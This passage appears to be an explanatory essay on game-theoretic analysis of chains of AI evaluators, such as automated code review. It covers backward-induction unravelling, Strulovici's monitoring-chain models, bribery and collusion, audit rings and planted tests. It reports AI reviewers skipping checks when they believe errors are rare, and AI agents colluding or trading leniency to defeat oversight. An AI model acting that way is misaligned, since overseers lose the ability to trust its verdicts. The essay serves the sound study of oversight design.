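# Sequential oversight of AI systems when each stage's incentives are uncertain

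## What a chain of AI evaluators is and how to predict its behaviour

A chain of AI evaluators is a series of evaluators acting in order, each judging the work or the report of an earlier one. Most of the evaluators are language models, usually with a person near the end, and the usual setting is software. For example, one model writes a change to a program, and a second reports whether the change is sound. A third reads that review and reports whether the second model did its job. Once a week, an engineer checks a few of the third model's audits, chosen at random, by hand. Each evaluator's turn is a stage, and what an evaluator gains or loses from each report it could make is its stage incentive. The problem is to predict what the chain will do if every evaluator acts on its own incentive, and to determine whether that prediction still holds when no evaluator can be sure of the others' incentives,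 information or expectations.

A language model's incentives, if it has any, come from what its training rewarded and what its instructions define as success. An operator who keeps the reviewers whose verdicts hold up and replaces the rest also creates a kind of incentive. Economists write a human auditor's incentive as a numerical payoff. The same notation works for a machine, but the number stands for a tendency that someone still has to measure.

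### Chains already in use

Companies built these chains because their engineers could no longer read everything. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of code changes per developer at Meta rose 51 per cent in a year, with AI agents behind more than four fifths of the growth, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Meta responded with a funnel named RADAR. Fixed rules first exclude sensitive code, then a statistical model scores how likely the change is to cause an incident, and finally a language model reads the code itself. The language model may accept a change only if it can assign every part to a listed safe category, such as the removal of dead code, and rates its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. An AI-written change that passes every layer enters the codebase with no human review, after a delay during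 which a person can still reject it.

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Engineers later reverted its changes at a third of the rate for other changes, and production incidents were fifty times rarer. These ratios somewhat overstate how well RADAR reviews, because the funnel sends riskier changes elsewhere, and Adams and colleagues do not present them as causal estimates.

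*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a longer chain, used by the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's model Claude writes about 90 per cent of the code. Before a change becomes a pull request (a formal proposal to merge it), Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the change in a fresh context. Several agents then look for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on each bug they find. A classifier decides from the risk of the change whether no person, one person or two people must approve it. Human review therefore depends on the classifier's risk rating, whereas the engineer in the sketch above audits at random, and this difference affects what an evaluator can expect. The human role is also shrinking. When Anthropic offered its review agents to customers in March 2026, its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* still described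 approval as a human decision.

It is harder to say how common this is outside the large AI companies. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, paid for by a vendor of AI review tools. Forty-seven per cent said that their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. Asked who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it, 48 per cent named the person who requested the change and only 14 per cent the person who approved it. If blame does fall this way, a human approver's stage incentive to review carefully is rather weak.

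### Who checks the last checker

The question of who oversees the overseers is much older than computers. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) compared two ancient answers. The Roman poet Juvenal thought it useless to put wives under guard, since the guards could not be trusted either. Plato had been more hopeful, and found it absurd that the guardians of a city should themselves need oversight. Anyone who builds a chain of evaluators sides with Juvenal, because the reason for adding a reviewer, that the writer may be wrong, also applies to the reviewer.

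In an experiment on how well models follow instructions, *Logical AI OS* (2026) had two AI auditors review 214 verdicts that an automatic checker had given on the answers of three models. Of these, 94 were verdicts of "violated" on requests that could be checked only by parsing the structure of an answer, for instance by counting the items in a list. The first auditor judged only 30 of the 94 correct. It attributed 49 to measurement errors, such as failing to recognise a numbered list as a list, and the other 15 to misinterpretations of the request. Without the audit, these errors would have counted against the models that wrote the answers. But the two auditors disagreed about 27 of the 214 verdicts, and a further judge would have to settle those.

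Practitioners run into the same regress. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) found, in interviews and trials of agent-assisted auditing, that people using the auditing agents wanted to know how reliable those agents were. It sensibly recommends evaluating the agents periodically alongside the system under audit, which adds another stage to the chain.

Putting a person at the end of the chain is not enough by itself, because that person may not fully understand the work under review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that AI review cannot replace human understanding of AI systems until someone proves that such review is adequate, and proposes auditing whether people have that understanding. It also concedes that people might use AI tools to answer the audit questions without understanding the answers. In the survey that Kerner reports, 82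 per cent said that people still check all or most of the code AI writes by hand before merging it. But 58 per cent said they understand what the code is meant to do without following every detail, and another 11 per cent said they mainly make sure that it runs and passes its tests.

A chain of evaluators has to end somewhere, and nobody checks the last evaluator's verdict against anything unless the chain ends in or passes through an anchor. An anchor is a point whose verdict does not depend on further checking, such as a known outcome (the program crashed) or a judge whom everyone has good reason to trust.

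There are two quite different ways for a stage to fail. The checker in *Logical AI OS* looked and got it wrong. So, perhaps, did some of the reviewers that interest the software blogger paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, who points out that every AI reviewer in the Claude Code chain is the same model and so may share the same blind spots. paddo's own logs hold 51 reviews in which another company's model went over a change that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 of those reviews found a serious bug. (The numbers are rough, as paddo says. Several reviews often fell on the same change, so the serious bugs come from only about ten changes, and one large change accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews. Some of the bugs also arrived between Claude's review and the second one.)

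A reviewer can also fail by not looking. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on AI-written drafts, planting wrong figures in some of them and varying what it told the reviewer about how often errors occur. When 30 per cent of the drafts had an error but the reviewer had been told 3 per cent, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft than when it had been told the true rate. Nine lookups were enough to catch every planted error, so the reviewer could find them but decided, based on the error rate it believed, that doing so was not worth the effort. A reviewer that approves without checking at all is said to rubber-stamp. More capable models will misread fewer lists, but capability alone gives a reviewer no reason to look, and game theory can help predict whether it will decide to.

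### Solving a game from its last move

Game theorists draw a situation in which players move in turn as a game tree. As *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (Apt and Simon, 2022) defines it, each branching point belongs to one player, the branches are that player's possible moves, and each end point gives every player a payoff. A strategy is a plan that names a move for every point at which the player might have to act, including points that play may never reach.

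Backward induction solves the tree by working from the last choice back to the first. It takes a branching point whose branches all lead straight to end points, selects the branch with the highest payoff for the player choosing there, and replaces everything below the branching point with that branch's payoffs. Repeating this step shrinks the tree until only the starting point remains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the reasoning with David Hume's example of two farmers whose corn ripens at different times. Each needs the other's help with the harvest. Once the farmer whose corn ripens first has brought in his harvest, he has nothing more to gain, so he will not return the favour. His neighbour foresees this and does not help him, and both lose corn they could have saved.

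The plans that backward induction produces form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing its plan at any point in the tree, including points that play never reaches. The more familiar Nash equilibrium requires only that no player could do better by switching plans, given the others' plans. Suppose an auditor threatens to redo a review from scratch whenever the reviewer approves too quickly. If the reviewer believes the threat and slows down, the auditor never has to act on it, and neither side gains by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if redoing a review would leave the auditor worse off than accepting a hasty approval, the auditor would not carry out the threat, so the equilibrium is not subgame-perfect.

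The method requires players to know a good deal about one another, though theorists dispute exactly how much. It is still the natural place to start, because it gives a definite answer that we can then test for failures.

### Three reviewers

Three reviewers report in order on a piece of work that is flawed with probability 1/2. Each says either "sound" or "flawed" without seeing any earlier report. A reviewer can check the work, which reveals whether it is flawed but reduces the reviewer's payoff by 1, or report without checking. Reviewer 1 gains 4 if its report matches reviewer 2's, and reviewer 2 gains 4 if its report matches reviewer 3's. Reviewer 3 receives a fixed amount whatever it reports.

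An operator who does not know the truth often has only the next reviewer's verdict to judge an evaluator by, even though rewarding agreement may seem risky. A team that scored its bug-hunting agents by how many of their findings survived a vote would be doing much the same.

Reviewer 3 would lose 1 by checking and gain nothing, so it says "sound" without checking. Reviewer 2 expects this. If it also says "sound" without checking, it is certain to match reviewer 3 and earn 4. If it checks and reports what it finds, it matches only when the work is sound, which is half the time, and earns 4 × 1/2 − 1 = 1 on average. So reviewer 2 says "sound" without checking. Reviewer 1 faces the same choice, with reviewer 2 in place of reviewer 3, and does the same. The operator therefore learns nothing about the work from the three approvals.

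One might object that flat pay leaves reviewer 3 indifferent between the two words, so that "sound" is just an assumption. It is, but nothing hangs on it. If reviewer 3 always said "flawed", or tossed a coin, its report would still have no connection with the state of the work, and reviewer 2 could not improve its chance of a match by learning the truth. (There is a more technical wrinkle. Because the reviewers do not see earlier reports, the tree has no smaller self-contained game beginning at reviewer 2, and the cutting procedure does not apply to the letter. Reasoning from the end works all the same, since each reviewer's pay depends on the next report and on no earlier one.)

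The chain unravels when honest checking fails at the last stage and the failure spreads back to every earlier one. Economists have proved similar results for much wider classes of chain, but these three reviewers are enough to show the mechanism.

#### Adding a reviewer who might be honest

So far, every player has known the others' payoffs and how they respond to them. A game has incomplete information when some player does not know another's payoffs or beliefs. Game theorists use "imperfect information" for the separate case where a player cannot see another's moves, and the example will now have both. The standard treatment goes back to *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967). Each player is one of several possible types. A type includes the player's tastes and, as the economics reference site Econlib explains, the probabilities the player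 assigns to the other players' types.

For games with types, the usual counterpart of subgame-perfect equilibrium is perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It consists of a plan for every type of every player and a belief at every point where someone has to act. Each plan must be the best one given the beliefs. The beliefs must follow from the plans by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, at every point the plans could lead to. In the three-reviewer chain, each reviewer sees only the result of its own check, so it has little to update on and relies mostly on the beliefs it started with.

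Now suppose that with probability q, reviewer 3 is an honest type that checks and reports the truth whatever it is paid. With probability 1 − q, it is an ordinary type that says "sound". Reviewer 2's expected earnings are then as follows.

| Reviewer 2's plan | Reviewer 3 honest | Reviewer 3 not honest | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check, then report the truth | 3 | 1 | 1 + 2q |
| Say "sound" without checking | 2 | 4 | 4 − 2q |
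| Say "flawed" without checking | 2 | 0 | 2q |

Saying "flawed" without checking is never the best plan. Of the other two plans, checking is better when 1 + 2q > 4 − 2q, which means q > 3/4. Reviewer 2 must also earn more by reporting a flaw it has found than by hiding it. Saying "flawed" at that point earns 4q and saying "sound" earns 4(1 − q), so reporting the flaw earns more whenever q > 1/2, which q > 3/4 guarantees.

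A threshold of three quarters is high. At q = 0.6, reviewer 3 is more likely honest than not, but reviewer 2 still rubber-stamps, because that has an expected payoff of 2.8, against 2.2 for checking. More generally, if a match earns m and checking subtracts c, the threshold is 1/2 + c/m. The operator can lower it from 0.75 to 0.51 by raising the reward for a match from 4 to 100, but no reward can bring it below one half. When q is below one half, reviewer 3 is more likely to call flawed work "sound" than to report the flaw, so reviewer 2 has a better chance of matching it on flawed work by saying "sound" without checking than by reporting the truth.

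#### What reviewer 1 thinks reviewer 2 thinks

Suppose that q is 0.9. Whether reviewer 1 checks turns out to depend on how the reviewers know this.

A fact is mutual knowledge when every player knows it, even if they don't know that the others do. It is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a class in which each student has privately learned that the instructor will be late, and may believe that she alone knows. When one student says it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but everyone now knows that the others know, and the fact becomes common knowledge.

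If q = 0.9 is common knowledge, reviewers 1 and 2 both check, so the chain works up to its last stage. Reviewer 2 checks because checking earns it 2.8, while saying "sound" blindly earns 2.2. Reviewer 1 can do the same calculation, so it expects reviewer 2 to report truthfully. If reviewer 1 checks, it is therefore certain of a match and earns 4 − 1 = 3 after the cost of checking, compared with 2 for a blind "sound".

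Now take away only the common part. Both reviewers still know that q is 0.9, but reviewer 1 is not sure what reviewer 2 has heard. It thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that reviewer 2 believes q to be 0.5, in which case reviewer 2 would earn 2 by checking and 3 by saying "sound", and would rubber-stamp. So reviewer 1 gives only a 70 per cent chance that reviewer 2 will check. (In Harsanyi's terms, reviewer 2 has two types with identical pay and different beliefs.)

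If reviewer 1 checks and reports the truth, its report matches reviewer 2's whenever reviewer 2 checks, and half the time when reviewer 2 does not. The probability of a match is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, which gives an expected reward of 3.4, or 2.4 after subtracting 1 for checking. If reviewer 1 says "sound" without checking, its report matches half the time when reviewer 2 checks and always when reviewer 2 does not. The probability of a match is then 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65, which gives a higher expected reward of 2.6, so reviewer 1 rubber-stamps.

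The payoffs haven't changed, and reviewer 3 is exactly as likely to be honest as before. Reviewer 2 knows that probability, q, and still checks, so reviewer 1's caution earns it an average of 2 when checking would have earned it 3. Reviewer 1 lacks only the knowledge that reviewer 2 knows q. An operator could supply that by announcing q to both at once, if both can be relied on to draw the inference, but telling each of them separately would not help.

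### Four views of such chains

People disagree about which features of this example carry over to real chains of evaluators. The most pessimistic view is that when evaluators are self-interested, honest checking breaks down from the last evaluator backwards, as it does in the example when none of the three reviewers is honest. A second view is that an operator can get evaluators to check honestly by using planted tests (cases whose right answer the operator already knows) and comparing several evaluators' reports. A third is that the operator only needs to fix one point in the chain, an anchor, because the incentive to check can spread from there to the other stages. The fourth mostly ignores incentives and treats each stage as a fallible filter, so the chain's strength depends on how much each filter misses and whether they all miss the same things.

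## The view that self-interested chains unravel from the end

Bruno Strulovici, an economist at Northwestern University, has written several papers on the most pessimistic of these views. Strulovici (2020), in *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?*, introduces it with a doping test. An agency takes two samples of an athlete's blood. One laboratory tests sample A, and if the result is positive, a second laboratory tests sample B. Testing uses up the blood, so nobody can contradict the second laboratory. If it would gain publicity from a guilty verdict, or if a sports federation is pressing it to clear the athlete, it can safely report the result it prefers. If it doesn't care either way, it has no reason to pay for the test. In each case, its report doesn't depend on what is in the blood.

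The first laboratory can predict that, whatever it reports, the second laboratory's verdict will not depend on whether the athlete doped. It therefore gains nothing by finding out what is in sample A, and has no reason to run an honest test either. Adding laboratories does not help if they report in turn, and neither does changing the rule for combining their verdicts.

The three reviewers unravelled in the same way, but their last member had flat pay, which an operator might hope to fix with a better contract. No contract can fix the problem for the two laboratories, because a contract can only reward or punish people according to what somebody reports, and nobody after the last laboratory could make an informed report.

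### Evidence that runs out

The formal model is much less restrictive than the doping test. It has an endless supply of investigators, who arrive one at a time, and a number of signals about a hidden fact, such as traces at a crime scene. Each investigator decides whether to search, at a cost c, and then makes a public report. If any signals remain, a search finds one with probability λ, and that signal is then gone. Nobody else sees whether the investigator searched, so one who didn't can make the same report as one who did.

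Apart from the cost of searching, an investigator's payoff depends on the whole sequence of public reports, including those still to come. It can reward agreement with later reports or a scoop that contradicts earlier ones, or reflect a prosecutor's wish for a conviction. Strulovici requires only that payoffs stay within fixed limits and do not depend directly on the hidden fact. He calls agents with such payoffs "non-ethical". He admits the label is loose, since a prosecutor who set out to convict the innocent would have payoffs that depend on the truth.

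Information attrition is a shrinking supply of evidence. Testing may use up the evidence, as with a blood sample, or the evidence may decay, or somebody may destroy it. Attrition can also have social causes. Once researchers have reported that a drug harms people, repeating the trial may be politically impossible.

Under Theorem 1, nobody ever searches in any equilibrium if, for even one value of k, the initial probability that at least k signals exist is below a certain positive threshold. The threshold for each k depends on the cost of searching, c, the range of payoffs and λ. For k = 1, suppose payoffs run from 0 to R. A search can raise an investigator's payoff by at most R, and only if a signal remains, so searching is worthwhile only if the probability that one remains is at least c/R. For k = 2, suppose a second signal almost certainly does not exist. An investigator who finds a signal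 has then probably found the last one, so later investigators probably cannot confirm or contradict the report. Strulovici extends this reasoning to every higher k by induction.

Any fixed limit on the number of signals, however high, therefore prevents investigators from searching at all. With 1,000 signals, for example, someone will use the first only if someone later might use a second, and that person in turn needs the possibility of a third. Far enough along this chain, the investigators reach a point where almost certainly no more than one signal remains, which puts them in the position of the two laboratories. Nobody searches there, so nobody searches just before it, and so on back to the start, leaving all 1,000 signals unused. Strulovici calls this "virtual" attrition because the scarcity that removes the incentive to search never actually occurs.

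Strulovici shows that a version of Theorem 1 also holds with witnesses, who receive a signal without effort and whose private preferences affect which report they want to make, if each discovery makes it more likely that nothing is left to find. The result therefore doesn't require searching to take effort. A witness can report honestly without effort, but if later reports will not depend on the truth, the witness's own preferences decide what it says.

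### Evidence that anyone can check again

Reading a mathematical proof or a change to a program does not use it up as evidence. Strulovici's results for this kind of evidence are positive. Theorem 2 shows that honest checking can occur in equilibrium even when the supply of signals is finite, provided the chance that another signal exists stays the same no matter how many have already been found. When the supply is unlimited, Proposition 1 describes a way to pay for honest checks.

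To illustrate the scheme, suppose reviewers examine a piece of work one after another, and each check is right two times in three. At the start, the work is as likely to be sound as flawed. Reviewing stops when one verdict leads the other by two reports. Reviewers whose reports agree with the final verdict then each receive a reward, and those whose reports disagree each pay a fine of Q.

The operator sets the reward so that a reviewer who has not checked expects to earn nothing. If the first reviewer says "sound" without checking, and everyone afterwards checks, the final verdict will be "sound" with probability 0.7. The reward is therefore 3Q/7, where Q is the fine, because the expected reward of 0.7 × 3Q/7 then equals the expected fine of 0.3 × Q. A reviewer who has checked and seen evidence that the work is sound puts the probability of a final "sound" at 7/9, and so expects to earn 7/9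 × 3Q/7 − 2/9 × Q, which is Q/9. Checking is therefore worthwhile if the fine is more than nine times the cost of a check.

The rewards also depend on how surprising a report is. When "sound" is one report ahead, another "sound" closes the case and earns nothing, while "flawed" reopens it and earns 1.5Q if the final verdict is "flawed". The same fine is large enough here. With larger fines and rewards, the operator can require a longer lead before reviewing stops, and so make the final verdict as reliable as it likes.

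This scheme avoids unraveling because it has no fixed last stage. Every reviewer can file at least one report that would bring in more reviewers. If the operator stopped after three reviewers, the argument about the two laboratories would apply again, even though the code was still there to read. The third reviewer could work out from the other reports which verdict would best serve its interests, without opening the file. Code reviewers therefore have the right kind of evidence for honest checking, but a chain with a set number of stages still unravels unless an anchor, such as a crash in production, can show that the last reviewer was wrong.

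### Monitors who can sell their silence

In the 2020 model, every investigator studies the same fact. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) instead models chains in which each monitor investigates the one before it and the two can make a deal.

An agent either commits a crime or does not. Monitor 1 may investigate at cost c, and an investigation exposes a guilty agent with probability λ. Monitor 1 then accuses the agent or closes the case. If it accuses the agent, monitor 2 may investigate whether monitor 1 had any evidence. If monitor 2 accuses monitor 1 of making the charge up, monitor 3 may investigate monitor 2, and so on for as long as the accusations continue. Each accuser receives a reward and each accused monitor pays a fine. An accusation without evidence counts as wrongful even if its target is guilty.

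A monitor's reward is R, and it pays a fine P if the next monitor accuses it. The previous monitor's accusation was wrongful with probability γ. The next monitor investigates truthfully with probability β and makes an accusation regardless of the facts with probability δ. The monitor has four strategies.

| Strategy | What the monitor does | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful investigation | Investigates and reports what it finds | λγ(R − δP) − c |
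| Blind accusation | Makes an accusation without investigating | R − (λβ + δ)P |
| Switching | Investigates, then makes an accusation whatever it finds | λγ(R − δP) − c + (1 − λγ)(R − (λβ + δ)P) |
| Closing | Ends the case without investigating | 0 |

A monitor that catches its predecessor can offer to keep quiet for a bribe. If it publishes the discovery instead, the predecessor pays a fine and the monitor earns a reward R, less the fine it may have to pay if the next monitor falsely accuses it. If the predecessor would lose more than the monitor would gain, some bribe leaves both better off, and the discovery stays secret. To prevent this, each monitor's reward must be at least the previous monitor's fine plus the expected cost of a false accusation. When the rewards violate this condition, monitors conceal every true discovery, so every public accusation is a lie. Strulovici therefore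 looks for honesty in "collusion-free" equilibria, where the condition holds and the monitors make no deals.

By Lemma 2, if a blind accusation has a positive expected payoff, the monitor always makes an accusation, because a blind accusation beats closing the case and switching beats truthful investigation. Honest work is therefore possible only if R is at most (λβ + δ)P. Lemma 3 is the unravelling step. If one monitor never investigates truthfully, the monitor before it fares the same whether its own accusation is true or false, so neither it nor any earlier monitor investigates truthfully. By Lemma 4, β, the probability that the next monitor investigates truthfully, must be at least c/P, because otherwise the risk of exposure is too small to justify the cost of an honest investigation.

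A monitor's possible fine must exceed its reward to deter blind accusations, because the fine is less certain than the reward. The next monitor's reward must be at least as large as that fine to deter bribery. Each reward must therefore be larger than the one before. If rewards have an upper limit and detection is imperfect, the rewards eventually reach that limit, and nobody investigates truthfully in any collusion-free equilibrium.

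### Rewards that grow by 2 per cent a stage

The proof also gives the slowest rate at which rewards can grow. If no reward may exceed a cap, each must be at least G times the last, where

G = 1 / (1 − (1 − λ) × c/cap).

Suppose an investigation costs 1 and detects a wrongful accusation 80 per cent of the time, and rewards are capped at 10. Then G = 1/(1 − 0.2 × 0.1) = 1/0.98, or about 1.02, so rewards must rise by about 2 per cent a stage. No monitor investigates for less than the cost, so the lowest possible starting reward is 1. Starting there, rewards pass the cap after about 114 stages. The operator then cannot pay a monitor enough both to work and to refuse a bribe, and by Lemma 3 the failure spreads back to monitor 1.

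Rewards must rise by at least 2 per cent a stage, and that minimum applies when the next monitor investigates truthfully only one time in ten, the lowest rate Lemma 4 permits. If the monitor investigated truthfully half the time and made blind accusations the other half, rewards would have to rise by 11 per cent a stage. Raising the cap to 100 lowers G to about 1.002 and postpones the end to around stage 2,300, but the conclusion is the same.

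This proof is an odd one to rely on in practice, because it requires monitor 1 to give up on honest work over what would happen at stage 114, which a chain of accusations would almost never reach. In a chain with a fixed last monitor, Lemma 3 is enough by itself, without the growing rewards. The argument also fails if detection is perfect, since G is then exactly 1.

A more serious limitation for code review is that a monitor in this model can always close a case without risk by reporting that it found nothing, because nobody investigates monitors that do so. With AI reviewers, the main worry is an unearned approval, and an auditor would normally check approvals as well as complaints. Strulovici sketches an extension in which every monitor may be investigated, whatever it reports. The extension has two detection rates, one for wrongful accusations and one for monitors that shirked or hid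 evidence. If the two rates add up to less than 1, the fines must again grow without limit along some path. If both are 80 per cent, they add up to 1.6, and Strulovici leaves open whether honest checking can survive.

An earlier abstract of the theory, *Can rules and institutions be sustained by self-interested agents?* (Strulovici 2016), gives another reason for late stages to fail. As successive monitors report that nothing is wrong, it becomes less likely that anything is left to find, until looking is no longer worth the effort. This can happen without bribes, and it resembles what happened in *Counting the Bandages*, where the AI reviewer made fewer lookups after the experimenters told it that errors were rare.

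### Guards in a ring

The obvious reply is to remove the last stage by arranging the stages in a circle. In his lecture, Hurwicz granted that having guards for the guards suggests an infinite regress, but he did not think it inevitable. He imagined three guards. Guard 1 watches a treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. He thought elections work similarly, because voters can remove the supervisors of a corrupt police force while the police guard the voters. A regress can also arise without bad incentives. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) derives one from the limits of what an evaluator can perceive, since certifying those limits takes a sharper evaluator with limits of its own.

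Hurwicz said that the ring succeeds if watching someone is enough to make that person truthful. But whether watching is enough is the point in dispute, and he gave no formal analysis of why a guard would bother to watch. *Peer discipline and incentives within groups* (Levine and Modica, 2016) supplies one. In its model, each member of a group acts once, for example by contributing to a common project. The members then go through rounds of audits, in which each audits the next in a circle. In the first round, each member checks whether their neighbour took the agreed action. In every later round, they check whether the neighbour carried out the previous audit. Audits are sometimes mistaken, and a result against a member always leads to the same fine. After each round, the process ends with a probability that the group chose in advance.

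Suppose an audit costs 1 and the fine is 10. A member that did its audit gets a bad result 10 per cent of the time, and a member that skipped it gets one 60 per cent of the time. If there is another round, skipping adds 0.5 × 10 = 5 to the expected fine, so a 20 per cent chance of another round is enough to offset the saving of 1. The same calculation applies in every round, so the fine never has to grow. The audits usually end quickly, but no member can be sure it is in the last round.

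The ring avoids Strulovici's growing rewards because its auditors choose only whether to audit. They earn nothing for accusing a neighbour, so they have no reason to invent a charge, and the basic model gives them no chance to sell their silence. Honest auditing is still only one possible equilibrium. If nobody audits, nobody risks anything by skipping an audit, so the members have no reason to start. Levine and Modica assume that the members agree on the better plan at an initial meeting.

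Levine and Modica address a problem with that meeting. If the members can meet once to set up the audits, they can meet again to cancel them. Once the original action is over, the remaining audits and fines are a pure loss to the group, so the members will cancel them if a second meeting is free. Everyone can foresee this, so the audits are ineffective from the start. The scheme survives only if another meeting would cost more than the remaining audits and fines. As an extreme way to ensure this, Levine and Modica suggest that everybody smash their phones with a hammer at the end of the first meeting.

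AI evaluators that share a message channel could easily hold such a meeting, and researchers have already observed AI agents colluding. Strulovici adds that a ring may be especially prone to deals, because each guard has some indirect control over the guard that watches it. A ring therefore avoids the problem of having a last stage but is still vulnerable to collusion.

### How much depends on bribes

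To see what would be left of the 2021 result if neighbouring monitors could not trade, we can keep the cost of an investigation at 1 and the detection rate at 80 per cent, and give every monitor the same reward of 3.75 and the same fine of 6.25 if the next monitor accuses it. In one equilibrium, each monitor investigates truthfully with probability 0.5, makes a blind accusation with probability 0.2 and closes the case with probability 0.3.

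To see why, suppose that the previous accusation was wrongful with probability one half. The expected payoff is then 0.4 × (3.75 − 1.25) − 1 = 0 for a truthful investigation and 3.75 − 0.6 × 6.25 = 0 for a blind accusation. Closing the case and switching are also worth 0, so no monitor can gain by changing its plan. This mixture produces wrongful and truthful accusations with equal probability, so the next monitor faces the same odds. (For monitor 1 to face them too, the original agent must be guilty half the time.) Working honestly half the time is a low standard, but monitors can sustain it indefinitely without larger rewards.

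The equilibrium breaks down if a predecessor can bribe the monitor that catches it. The monitor expects 2.5 from reporting, and the predecessor would lose 6.25, so both prefer any bribe between those amounts to a report. The equilibrium held with imperfect detection and selfish monitors, and the impossibility arose only when bribery was added.

Language models have no money to bribe each other with, but they might trade leniency by approving each other's work. They would have to recognise an offer and trust each other to keep the bargain. A reviewer with no memory of earlier jobs would have difficulty getting a favour returned. In Strulovici's model, a bribe is worth exactly as much to the monitor that takes it as it costs the monitor that pays it, whereas leniency may be worth much less to the recipient than the giver loses by granting it.

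An operator can also try to disrupt the bargaining. Ortner and Chassang (2018), in *Making Corruption Harder*, study a criminal who can bribe a monitor to destroy evidence. They show that randomising the monitor's incentives, and telling only the monitor what they are, can help. The criminal then does not know how large a bribe the monitor will accept, so some deals fail. Whether this works best depends on what private information the criminal and monitor already have, which the operator cannot observe. It would also help little if the monitor could name the price, since the monitor knows its own pay.

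The 2021 model has a single monitor at each stage. Strulovici concedes that two or more might find it harder to collude, although they would then have to agree on a joint finding. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, had already shown how a second supervisor can help even when every available supervisor is corruptible. Their scheme arranges rewards and punishments as in a prisoner's dilemma, the game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other. The two supervisors then police each other, which ends the regress without a third supervisor but adds the cost of the extra check.

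Two evaluators can also report at the same time, without seeing each other's answers. If the operator pays them for agreeing and each expects the other to check, checking can be worthwhile for both. But Strulovici (2020) points out that whoever collects the reports may want a particular verdict and may need a monitor too. Pei and Strulovici (2021), in *Robust Implementation with Costly Information*, also show that equal pay for any match can fail completely if there is even a tiny chance that one evaluator is biased, for example because the accused is a friend. In their repaired scheme, the court acquits unless both evaluators say "guilty", and a match on "guilty" pays more than a match on "innocent". A further message handles evaluators whose costs may be unusually high. If the evaluators care only about their pay and costs, however, there is still another equilibrium in which neither of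 them checks.

### Believing that somebody is honest

So far every evaluator has been self-interested, and everyone has known it. Strulovici says that his impossibility result depends on both conditions. If the first laboratory and the public believe that the second laboratory will test sample B honestly, the agency can hold the first laboratory to account for any discrepancy, which gives that laboratory a reason to do its own test properly. Even if the belief is false and the second laboratory plans to make up its result, the first will still test sample A as long as it does not suspect this.

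The reverse case, in which the second laboratory is honest but nobody believes it, is more troubling. The public ignores its findings, and the first laboratory, expecting a worthless report, sees no reason to be careful, so the second laboratory's honesty has no effect. Strulovici concludes that trust in honest behaviour can be self-fulfilling, and that losing this trust can do damage even if nobody has become less honest. For a chain of AI evaluators, installing a reliable model at the last stage may therefore not be enough. The earlier evaluators, or whatever process shaped their behaviour, must also have taken its reliability into account.

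The strength of belief needed depends on the pay. Strulovici notes that an evaluator with only a small probability p of being honest can still provide incentives for earlier evaluators, if those evaluators' rewards and punishments are of the order of 1/p. In the three-reviewer chain, no reward could make reviewer 2 check unless reviewer 3 was honest with a probability above one half, because a match on either word paid the same. Suppose instead that reviewer 3 is honest with a probability of only 0.1, and reviewer 2 earns 4 for a match on "sound" and 60 for a match on "flawed". Checking and reporting the truth then earns 4 on average after costs. A blind "sound" earns 3.8 and a blind "flawed" earns 3, so reviewer 2 checks.

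The scheme depends on knowing what a dishonest reviewer 3 would do. If the dishonest type said "flawed" by default instead of "sound", reviewer 2 would earn an average of 57 by reporting "flawed" without checking, compared with 29.2 for checking and reporting the truth. An operator who uses large rewards to make up for weak trust therefore needs a good idea of how the untrustworthy evaluators behave.

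It is also an open question whether language models are non-ethical in Strulovici's sense. A model that was rewarded in training for correct verdicts on cases with known answers may keep some tendency to answer correctly even when no later stage will check its verdict. Its payoff, loosely speaking, would then depend on the truth, so Theorem 1 would not apply.

Hurwicz thought some people do care in this way. He called them "intervenors", guardians whose ethical standards rule out corruption and who have the power to discipline others, and he counted certain judges among them. But he did not think every chain needed one. In one of his examples, officials took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share up to theirs. Senior judicial officials broke up the arrangement with a sting operation. Hurwicz attributed this to ambition, since arrests would advance their careers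 and protect them from blame. The economist David Rahman later built a formal contract on a similar principle, in which the person in charge secretly orders some violations to see whether the monitor reports them.

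## The view that honest checking can be bought with planted tests and compared reports

*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010) introduces this contract with a story about Ann, a restaurant owner who is too busy to count the money in the till. Bob's job is to compare the money with the bills every night and report whether they match. If Ann paid him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he would report one every night without counting, and a bonus for reporting a match would fail in the same way. If she paid him the same amount whatever he reported, he would have no reason to lie, but no reason to count either. Reviewer 3 in the three-reviewer chain, which receives flat pay, is in the same position.

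In Rahman's solution, Ann takes some money out of the till herself on certain nights, without telling Bob. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he reports none. Bob can't know which report will earn his wage unless he counts the money.

Planted tests are already used to check people's work. As Rahman points out, airport security agencies superimpose images of bombs on baggage inspectors' screens. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, people who judge images occasionally receive one whose quality the client already knows.

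### The worker and the monitor

The formal version has a worker, Friday, and a monitor, Robinson. Working costs Friday 1, and monitoring costs Robinson 1. Robinson learns whether Friday worked only if he monitors. Either way, he then reports "worked" or "shirked" to their employer.

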